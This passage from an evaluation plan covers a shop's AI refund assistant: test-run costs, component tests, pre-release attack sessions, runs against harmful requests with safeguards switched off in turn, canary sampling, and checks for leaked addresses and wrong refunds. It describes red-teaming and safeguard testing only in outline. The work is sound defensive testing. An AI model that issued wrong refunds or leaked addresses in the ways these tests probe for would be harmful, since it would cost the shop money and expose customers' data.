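| Every change | 50 difficult conversations | 50 | $22 |
| Before a release | Old and new versions on 2,300 ordinary conversations each | 4,600 | $2,024 |
| Before a release | Old and new versions on 200 difficult conversations each | 400 | $176 |
| Before a release | Six kinds of fault at each of five tool calls, with ten conversations for each | 300 | $132 |
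| Before a release | 100 harmful requests with each of three safeguards off, then each pair off | 600 | $264 |
| After a release | The same 50 difficult conversations every day | 1,500 a month | $660 a month |

On every change, the team would also run its component tests. The retriever gets several hundred questions, including some whose most similar page is out of date. The refund tool gets amounts copied from real traces, including currency signs, and the filter gets replies in exactly the form the product sends them. Fifty end-to-end conversations are too few to detect a small regression, but if all of them pass, a failure rate above about 6% on such conversations is unlikely.

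Before a release, the team should spend an afternoon going through its list of hazards for anything the change affects, and ask two people to attack the product for a few days. If the release changes both the model and the prompt, the team should also run the difficult conversations with only one of them changed, to tell whether a problem comes from a single change or from the combination.

The runs before a release cost about $2,600 in model fees, which is small compared with the harm they could prevent. If the shop limits refunds to 50 pounds, a rise in wrong refunds from 1% to 2% could cost it up to 5,000 pounds a month. A shop with 200 refund conversations a month would lose at most 100 pounds from the same rise, so it could reasonably skip the large comparison and have a person approve each payment. It should still run the tests for leaked addresses, because a refund limit doesn't reduce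 that harm.

Once the canary release has begun, staff should check 300 randomly chosen real conversations a month, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. If they find no wrong refunds, the true rate is probably below 1%. The daily conversations are meant to catch changes that suppliers make without notice.

Each confirmed failure should become a new end-to-end test, and also a component test if one part clearly broke its contract. The shop should bring in outside testers before it lets the assistant do something new, such as change delivery addresses, because its own tests will cover only the hazards its staff have already thought of.
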